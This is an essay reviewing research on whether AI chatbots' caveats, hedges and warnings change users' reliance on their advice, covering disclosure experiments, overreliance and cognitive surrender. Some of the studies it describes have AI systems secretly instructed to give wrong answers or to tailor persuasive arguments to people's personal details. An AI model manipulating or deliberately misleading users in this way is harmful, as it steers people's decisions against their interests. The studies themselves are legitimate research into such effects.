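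Even someone who follows the rule will sometimes act on wrong advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. Suppose accepting is the best policy, and the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a partly right answer as ½, someone who always accepts will average an error of 0.15 per task, even though accepting is the right decision. So if the employee's clause turns out badly, that alone doesn't show that she should have acted on the caveat. The £480 would show it if the figures were real.

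Chatbots may make some checks easier. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that users can quickly look up a fact, regenerate an answer or ask for the reasoning behind it, and treats these checks as a routine that need not express distrust. But an easy check may also have a low r. Asking the same model again could easily repeat the mistake, and a web search isn't necessarily better. In *The Decision to Verify*, consulting further AI sources predicted higher accuracy, while traditional web search did not.

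It also matters whether an answer makes checking easier or merely sounds as if someone has already checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit suggests that about a third of those appeals were false detections, which would still leave roughly 16 answers with an appeal to authority for every one with a web address. "Employment lawyers generally consider this fair" gives the employee a reason to lower her estimate of p but doesn't make it easier to check whether she should.

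### Why a standing disclaimer carries so little news

The rule needs a value for p, and a good caveat would help the user estimate it. Whether it does depends on how much more often it appears with wrong answers than with right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an answer is wrong once a caveat has appeared:

P(wrong | caveat) = P(caveat | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(caveat).

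Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same disclaimer, an answer with the disclaimer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as before the user read it. Now suppose the chatbot attaches a caveat to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones carry a caveat, so an answer with a caveat has a 40% chance of being wrong. The other 850 answers include 40 wrong ones, so a user who sees no caveat also learns something, since the chance of an error is then just under 5%.

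Selective caveats help most when the decision to check is close. Checking with the lawyer is worth £1,920 to the employee if the caveat appears and about £226 if it doesn't, so she should go either way if the fee is £150, but only when the caveat appears if the fee is £300.

Someone who believed that chatbots were almost never wrong could learn something from a standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", but only about chatbots in general and usually only the first time they read it. After that, a sensible user already allows for mistakes. Users also learn nothing about a particular answer's accuracy from a referral that appears with every legal question, but they may learn that the stakes are high, which affects L. "I have not seen your contract" is useful however often it appears, because it identifies what is missing.

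### How a caveat can backfire

People may take a caveat as a sign of honesty or skill. Sah and colleagues analysed more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men that they had localised prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar five-year results. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients, although the two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand. Surgeons who admit a bias may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Of the men who heard the surgeon admit a bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not. The men seem to have given more weight to the surgeon's profession than to the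 admitted bias.

Something similar may happen with AI, though the evidence here is only an anecdote. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people, one of whom felt more confident in an AI because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits.

A caveat might also work as permission to proceed. After typing "I know you're not a lawyer", the employee may feel she has been careful. Psychologists describe a related effect, moral licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. However, *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* failed to reproduce one well-known version of it with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. The idea that caveats work this way is plausible, but it is still a guess.

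Caveats can also shift blame. Sah observes that disclosure appeals to advisers partly because they can carry on as before and perhaps escape responsibility if things go wrong, on the principle of "buyer beware". So a company may have a good reason to keep a disclaimer even if it doesn't change what users do.

### Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

The best-known evidence that a caveat can leave people worse off comes from research on human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In their experiment, the adviser earned more if the person being advised guessed too high. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

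The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those the estimator saw a bold note about this incentive under the advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

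| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested $4 more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected to be discounted, and that they felt less guilty once they had given a warning.

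The harm to estimators is less clear than the usual summary of this study implies. Estimators tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often moved their guesses closer to the true value. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right. They earned less than without disclosure because their individual guesses were more scattered, but the fall in pay, from $1.59 to $1.25, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

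A second experiment, the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), dealt with most of these problems. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, each keeping the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

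Cain also reports a small test that is closer to a standing disclaimer. Before answering questions such as the size of the US population, 112 students saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. They also read one of four warnings about its source, such as that someone wanted their answers to be too high or, more vaguely, that someone might have wanted to sway them one way or the other. Their answers shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and which warning they read made no detectable difference. Because everyone received a warning, the test can't show that warnings do nothing, but it suggests that a specific warning worked no better than a vague one. That fits the finding by Bailey and colleagues that people give advice with a poor description only slightly less weight than advice with a neutral one.

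Later results are mixed. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, by Sah in 2019, as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that recipients guessed higher, were less accurate or discounted the advice more. When her data were pooled with the original's, disclosure still left recipients with less money. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure could help when advisers were able to avoid the conflict of interest, presumably because they preferred to have nothing to disclose.

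Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that several experiments favourable to disclosure made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. In some, recipients learned the true value after each round and could see that the advice fell outside any honest range. Outside the laboratory, biased advisers often believe what they recommend, and their clients rarely find out what the right answer was. The criticism seems fair, although Cain is defending his own earlier work. Sah warns that people may instead overcorrect and disregard valuable advice, and Sah and Feiler (2020) examined how disclosure affects the relationship between adviser and client when the advice is good.

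The best-supported finding, that advisers give worse advice after a disclosure, probably applies least to a chatbot that admits it may be wrong. A chatbot earns nothing when the employee signs, and a disclaimer that the interface prints under every answer need not affect the model's output. The chatbot's company is a closer parallel to the adviser. One reasonable worry is that the company might release a less careful product because its terms warn users, but these experiments didn't test that.

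Social pressure to follow advice probably transfers poorly to AI advisers as well. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people trust advice less but follow it more. In one experiment, 52% of participants took an adviser's bad recommendation when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it, because they didn't want to deprive the adviser of a reward. In a follow-up, compliance fell from 88% to 50% when participants could change their minds after the adviser had left. Someone using an AI alone at home has no human adviser present whose reward depends on their choice.

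Insufficient discounting is more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on the adviser's motives. If anything, "I may be wrong" is harder to adjust for than "I am paid if you guess high", because it doesn't indicate the direction of the error. But the estimators had only a number and a brief look at a jar, while the employee could have called a lawyer. The surgeon experiment may be the closest match. It involved no payment, and the researchers traced its effect to the surgeon's apparent expertise rather than to pressure to comply. When a chatbot mentions the contract it hasn't seen, the employee could easily get the impression that it knows what a lawyer would look for.

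## Whether caveats change what people do

The men in the surgeon experiment heard their caveat from a person. Researchers have also tested caveats given by AI systems or about them, and the results depend a good deal on the form of the caveat. We look first at how often chatbots give these caveats, and then at whether they work.

### How often chatbots give caveats

When members of the public ask about mental health, language models nearly always refer them to a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers. They wrote 19 case descriptions, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each prompt ended with one of five questions, such as what the model would recommend or whether any medication would help. Every model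 answered every prompt three times, and the researchers used another language model to classify the 35,055 answers.

Of these answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was otherwise unqualified to give medical advice. The 85% may be somewhat too high, because in a sample of 200 answers, human coders identified a referral in 74%, compared with 85% for the classifying model. The coders agreed with each other on only 77% of the sample, presumably because a passing mention of a doctor may or may not count as a referral.

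Relatives and patients got a referral in 95% of answers, compared with 66% for clinicians. It makes sense to refer clinicians less often, since they are already professionals, but a referral that appears in 95% of answers is almost a standing disclaimer. Whether an answer mentioned the model's own lack of qualifications depended mostly on the model. Fewer than 2% of answers from 21 of the models did, compared with about 90% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus, so two people with the same question could get very different warnings.

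The models also attached narrower caveats to particular suggestions. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can cause dependence, came up in 541 answers about generalised anxiety. All but two of them included a warning about dependence, a time limit or advice against using the drug as a first choice. A patient can raise any of these points with a doctor.

Only telling a patient to see a professional is less useful. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. A patient who followed advice to see a professional would usually have had to rely on the professional to mention it.

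Flathers and colleagues sent single messages directly to the models, without the instructions and on-screen notices that companies add to their chatbots. They also asked only about mental health, where developers have obvious reasons to be careful, so referrals may well be rarer in answers about severance pay.

### Following advice after a warning

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about a hobby. The researchers told every participant that the advice came from a language model and should be treated with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had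 followed the advice.

People seemed no more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to grade each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of participants reported following advice in the higher-stakes categories, and the rate did not fall detectably as the stakes rose. The lowest rate, among people with the most severe problems, was 62%.

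We can't tell from these figures whether the warning worked, because every participant received it. Without it, more people might have followed the advice, or just as many. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with the 75.6% above, so discussing a personal problem added about 16 percentage points to a rate that was already high. Both figures are self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

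People can also follow advice and still treat it cautiously. A participant who discussed the chatbot's suggestion with a friend and slept on it before going ahead would still count as having followed it. The advice was mostly safe. The researchers had installed a filter to block harmful replies, and after reviewing what it caught, they judged that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Most of the problems were fairly minor too. When an error is unlikely and would do little harm, the checking rule often favours going ahead. This is a weaker defence of following the high-stakes advice, where one would expect at least some people to hold back.

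The trial did vary how careful the chatbot was. About half of the people discussing personal problems talked to a version with extra instructions to give advice safely. This version made slightly fewer suggestions, but people were about as likely to follow them. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant had more effect, raising the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

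### Hedges at the start of an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an early experiment that varied a language model's caveats, published in 2024 as *I'm Not Sure, But*. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, so they are little guide to how accurate chatbots are now, but the experiment is still useful evidence of how people react to caveats.

The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could look up anything they liked. Some worked without AI. The rest saw an AI answer to each question, and four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

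| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The 58.4% for people without AI is how often they independently reached the same answer as the AI, since they never saw its answers. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

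The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues had assigned them at random, which made a hedged answer as likely to be right as any other. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, extra checking was bound to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same random hedges would mostly have wasted people's time.

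The hedges also left much of the overreliance in place. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered correctly 65% of the time, compared with 33% of the time for those who saw the AI's answers without hedges and 52% when the wrong answer carried a first-person hedge. The first-person hedge thus reversed somewhat more than half of the drop in accuracy, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

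Impersonal hedges did affect which answers people agreed with. The group that saw them agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. The group's average barely fell because its members agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than people who never saw a hedge did. One participant, from the first-person group, explained that when the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was mostly correct. So hedging some answers might make the others look more reliable. That is useful if the AI hedges mainly when it is wrong, but misleading if it hedges at random, as it did here.

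People's explanations for the hedges also varied. Of the 186 participants who saw them, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. That is a good reason to check the answer. A few gave other explanations, including that the AI was avoiding responsibility in case it was wrong. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" that way has less reason to act on it.

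### Showing which part is uncertain

Marking the doubtful words or reasoning step in an AI's answer would show people what to check, which a hedge at the start doesn't do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions using an AI that got half of them wrong. Participants could click links in the AI's answer or use a search panel beside it.

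One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw the answer's words shaded in red, with darker shades for more uncertain words. The last group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for those who saw no scores. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the answer look checked, but the experiment didn't test this. The shading was also a poor guide to factual errors, because it was based on the probability the model assigned to each word. A model can split its probability between "often" and "usually" while assigning a high probability to the wrong drug.

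The diagram reduced people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, yet they also checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, against 56% in the group without scores, and ran searches on 25%, against 34%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability for themselves without looking elsewhere. If so, it didn't help them judge better, since accuracy was about 65% with or without it. The caveat backfired in the sense used earlier, because it reduced checking, although people's answers were not detectably worse.

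The single score for the whole answer had no detectable effect on agreement and didn't significantly change how often people clicked or searched. It did make them a little less confident in their own answers, so they may have understood the caveat and felt some doubt without doing much about it.

The experiment shows that extra detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful, but it doesn't show that precise caveats are worse than vague ones. The three displays looked completely different, so the diagram might have discouraged checking because it was a diagram. The scores were typical of current methods, which often give high confidence to wrong answers. The rise in agreement with word shading was small and was one of many comparisons, so it may not replicate.

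None of the displays contained a caveat like "I have not seen your contract", whose truth doesn't depend on how well the model estimates its own confidence.

### Warnings given before the advice

Many services warn users once, before they have asked anything. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments on such warnings. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A label above each picture gave the AI's recommendation. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mixture of colours. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

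In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, half read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.)

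| Experiment and message | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First: no information | 29% | 19% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: general warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the rate of success. The averages in their first experiment fit this, but the statistical support is thin. People who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes than people who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either group. Earlier results, which the paper reviews, are mixed. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the framing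 affected how people used an automated aid. Kim and Song, however, found that people were less willing to accept an AI's recommendations when they saw either figure than when they saw none, and that it made no difference which figure they saw. Almost any concrete number may help a little.

The general warning is closer to the disclaimers that chatbots display. It clearly reduced mistakes in the second experiment, but the same wording had no detectable effect in the third while the AI was on. The average across the two experiments, weighted by size, is a reduction of about eight percentage points from a rate of roughly a third. That would be worthwhile for a sentence that is so easy to display, but most of the mistakes would remain.

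In the third experiment, the warning may have had a delayed benefit. Once the AI was off, people who had read the warning made mistakes on 15% of the critical samples, not significantly more than people who had never had the AI. People who had used the AI without the warning made mistakes on 24%, which was significantly more than those who had never had it. The researchers take this to mean that the warning stopped people from learning the AI's error. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence is only suggestive.

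The 4% in the last row matters most for the question of unheeded caveats. The employee would have had to find and pay a lawyer to act on her caveat, but these participants only had to look at the picture in front of them, and people without the AI almost never got it wrong. In the third experiment, people who had been warned still went wrong on nearly a third of the critical samples. They could have done better, so this is overreliance by the definition given earlier, and the effort or expense of checking can hardly explain it.

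Participants may have followed the AI's wrong labels because they had nothing to lose. The patients were imaginary, and the online participants received a fixed payment of about £1.30, so following the label may have seemed a reasonable way to get through the task. People also differed widely in how often they followed the wrong labels. Among those who were warned, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, larger than the average, which suggests that some followed them most of the time and many others hardly ever did.

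### When people already know that the AI makes mistakes

The same experiments offer some evidence about caveats that come from the user, such as the employee's "I know you're not a lawyer". After the task, Vicente and Matute asked participants how often they thought the AI had been wrong. It had been wrong 16.7% of the time. In the first experiment, participants told nothing about its accuracy guessed 22.3% on average, which was closer than the average guess of either group that had been given a figure. But they also made the most mistakes on the critical samples. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had the AI's help said they had noticed errors, and they put the error rate at about 20%. So people can estimate an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still follow its wrong advice.

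The questions came at the end, so some participants may have noticed the errors only after following several wrong recommendations. People can also know that an AI is wrong one time in five without knowing which recommendations to doubt. They are then in much the same position as people given a standing disclaimer, except that they worked out the error rate themselves.

In all three experiments, however, people who expressed more trust in medical AI also made more mistakes on the critical samples. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.42, so differences in trust were associated with roughly an eighth to a sixth of the variation in mistakes. Because trust was measured after the task, following the AI without noticing a problem might also have led people to trust it more.

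People do sometimes act on their own caveats. Many participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, including some who saw no uncertainty scores, said they had checked the AI because they knew such systems make mistakes. Some remembered getting wrong answers from chatbots. A memory like that may be more persuasive than a general belief that AI is fallible. But the experiment also put a search panel next to the question, which reminded people to check and made checking easy. The employee had nothing similar on her screen for finding a lawyer.

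### What users type after a caveat

The researchers chose the task in all of these experiments, whereas conversation logs show people pursuing their own questions. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of replies to checkable answers either asked for support ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). They also tested whether such replies were more common after certain kinds of wording.

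Expressions of uncertainty made only a small difference. When an answer contained one, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, after adjusting for factors such as topic, model and answer length. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 when the chatbot sounded unsure. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Disclaimers were also associated with more checking and more challenging, without clearly favouring either. Suggestions that the user verify the answer had a stronger association, with both ratios 23–24% higher.

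These associations don't establish cause and effect, because a chatbot may express uncertainty more often when a question is hard, and people may question answers to hard questions anyway. Even so, the wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the features of the answer scored 0.55. The topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59.

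Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge an answer if they had done so the previous time. This does not by itself show that one sceptical reply leads to another, because the figure mixes sceptical conversations with trusting ones. If one user questions nearly everything and another questions nothing, most of the first user's sceptical replies will follow other sceptical replies, even if no reply influences the next.

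When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, most of the association disappeared. Their main estimate was slightly negative (−2.9 points). It was near zero in conversations with at least five relevant replies and +3.9 points in those with at least ten. Correcting for a known bias in short conversations gave +7.6 points. There may be a small carry-over, but most of the pattern comes from differences between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common among people seeking technical help (14.0%) than among those seeking help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because faults in code show up sooner than faults in prose.

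This makes it doubtful that prompting a user to check one answer will make them much more watchful for the rest of the conversation. It also fits the finding in *The Decision to Verify* that people's prior trust in chatbots affects checking more than the answers do.

The other 71.3% of replies count as "accepting", although some of those users may have checked elsewhere. Many of the answers also contained no caveat. The researchers included only answers that were followed by another message, so the employee would not be in the data if she had closed the chat without replying. The missing users probably include both people who stopped to check elsewhere and people who acted immediately.

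A language model labelled the replies. One person reviewed a sample of those it had marked as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed, so the true share could be higher than 28.7%.

### Specific and standing caveats

The best evidence here on standing caveats comes from the general warning in the second and third tissue-sample experiments, which helped in one and made little difference in the other while the AI was on. The trial of personal advice can't show whether a warning helps, because everyone in it got one. Todkar's small survey, which also covered the placement of disclaimers, adds very little. A standing caveat probably does some good on average, but not enough for a company to assume that users who have seen it will be careful.

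Hedges on particular answers have worked better. People checked other sources more often and agreed with the AI less, mainly on the answers that carried the hedge. These hedges were placed at random, so hedges that tracked the AI's errors ought to work better still. But specificity can't be all that matters, because the shaded words and the diagram were more specific and didn't work better. One difference is that "I'm not sure" leaves the reader wondering whether the answer is right, while a diagram of arguments and percentages seems to settle the question. People may stop checking when a caveat looks like the result of a check. Testing this guess would require giving people the same information in both forms.

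None of these experiments compared a standing disclaimer with a specific caveat on the same task. They also didn't test caveats that identify missing information, such as "I have heard only your side", which seem the most useful kind for personal advice. Researchers could test these fairly easily by giving people a contract, having a chatbot advise them without seeing it, and recording how many paste in the relevant clause before deciding.

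Referrals can be specific too, but when they are as common as they were in the models' answers to patients, people can reasonably treat them as routine. People might take each referral more seriously if a chatbot made fewer of them. But the chatbot might sometimes leave out a referral that someone badly needed, and in mental health that could be much worse than giving one that the person ignores.

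## How reliance builds within one conversation

Suppose the employee with the severance offer talks with the chatbot for an hour before signing, instead of asking just one question. She asks whether the pay is fair, argues about the non-compete clause, mentions her savings and her two children, and moves on to which jobs she could take next. By the end she relies on the chatbot for far more than she first asked about, though she never decided to.

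Researchers have studied parts of this process separately, but none of the experiments below follows people through all of it. How the parts connect is partly guesswork.

### An answer is available

Before she opens the chatbot, the employee thinks "I don't know whether the offer is fair", which gives her a reason to ask a colleague or a lawyer. In the film quiz described earlier, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they could consult an AI. The quiz comes from a series of five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The later experiments examined confidence and whether money would make people more careful.

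In one experiment, 812 people rated their confidence after every question on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. Declined questions explain little of that gap. People without the AI declined 17% of the questions, and even if they rated all of those at zero, their confidence in the answers they did give would have averaged only about 36. The share of correct answers was 28% without the AI and 10% with it. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

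The researchers then paid half of the participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants neither gained nor lost money by declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule stated once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| AI on request, reminder with each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
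| AI answer shown automatically, reminder with each question | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that having the AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. With reminders, money raised the rate of declining by a few percentage points whether or not people had the AI, although for those without it the increase was clear only in the second experiment. The AI's own effect stayed large throughout, even when its answer simply appeared on the screen, as AI summaries do in search engines.

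Playing for money made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the middle experiment, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. But they still got 76% of the questions wrong and declined 8%, so they lost about 6 cents a question. People playing for money without the AI lost about half a cent.

These losses depend on questions chosen to trip up the AI. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. With a better AI, fewer "I don't know" answers could mean that more people knew the answer. Nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right. They probably would, since participants received no feedback and had no easy way to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

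### The answer replaces the person's own reasoning

The employee could still treat the chatbot's answer as one opinion to weigh against her own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, instead of working one out, "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

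Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation either way.

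People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Comparing the two groups is safer, and it shows that bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. That average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat has no effect, the whole drop comes from the 53% of puzzles on which people did open it, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

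Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get wrong advice more often were not detectably less confident.

It is less clear that these people had stopped reasoning. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of the wrong-advice cases across their three experiments. That definition includes someone who read the explanation carefully and fell for the same tempting mistake. Similarly, when the employee writes "this seems fair, I should just sign, right?", she may already have thought about the offer, though too optimistically, before the chatbot agrees with her.

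The third experiment provides better evidence that people weren't trying very hard. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of all advice.

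Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered. In the film quiz, money without feedback had only a modest effect, which suggests that feedback helped. But the tasks also differed, since people can work out a puzzle by reasoning but not the colour of a cartoon turtle. The employee has plenty at stake but gets no feedback that evening, and she may not learn what the clause means until a new employer asks about it.

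Wrong advice still lowered accuracy when participants received money and feedback. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle the rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where wrong advice was available, accuracy rose only from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap between working alone and having a misleading adviser grew from about 12 percentage points to 19.

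In the remaining experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate, but they consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a limit (49.9% versus 53.9% of the time) and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). A midnight deadline might therefore worsen the employee's judgment without making her rely more on the chatbot.

### The adviser adapts to the person

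As the conversation goes on, the chatbot has more information about the employee, so it can mention her children and savings and match her tone. In the UK trial described earlier, giving the chatbot personal details slightly raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice. Three experiments from 2026 help show which kinds of adaptation matter, though their results don't entirely agree.

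Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 US investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data and arguments on both sides. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's own view. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values. It also matched its manner of speaking to the personality of half of the participants, chosen independently of the first half. Neither change altered the evidence or the order of the arguments.

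When the AI tailored its arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. They also moved closer to the ranking it recommended. Matching participants' personality had no reliable effect. Participants who heard tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of how trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct the AI was were not detectably higher.

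The effect was narrower than those percentages suggest. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's view by the same amount with or without tailoring. Any of the rankings was defensible, so the experiment shows that the AI influenced participants but not that they made mistakes as a result. The AI was also unusually insistent in arguing for its ranking, and participants had to send five messages before they could rank the companies again.

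*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found no such effect on decisions. Its 407 UK participants read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for the project's risks. An AI then argued against the experts. Some participants got a warm version with praise and emojis, and some got explanations that drew analogies with their work, studies or hobbies. In every version, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

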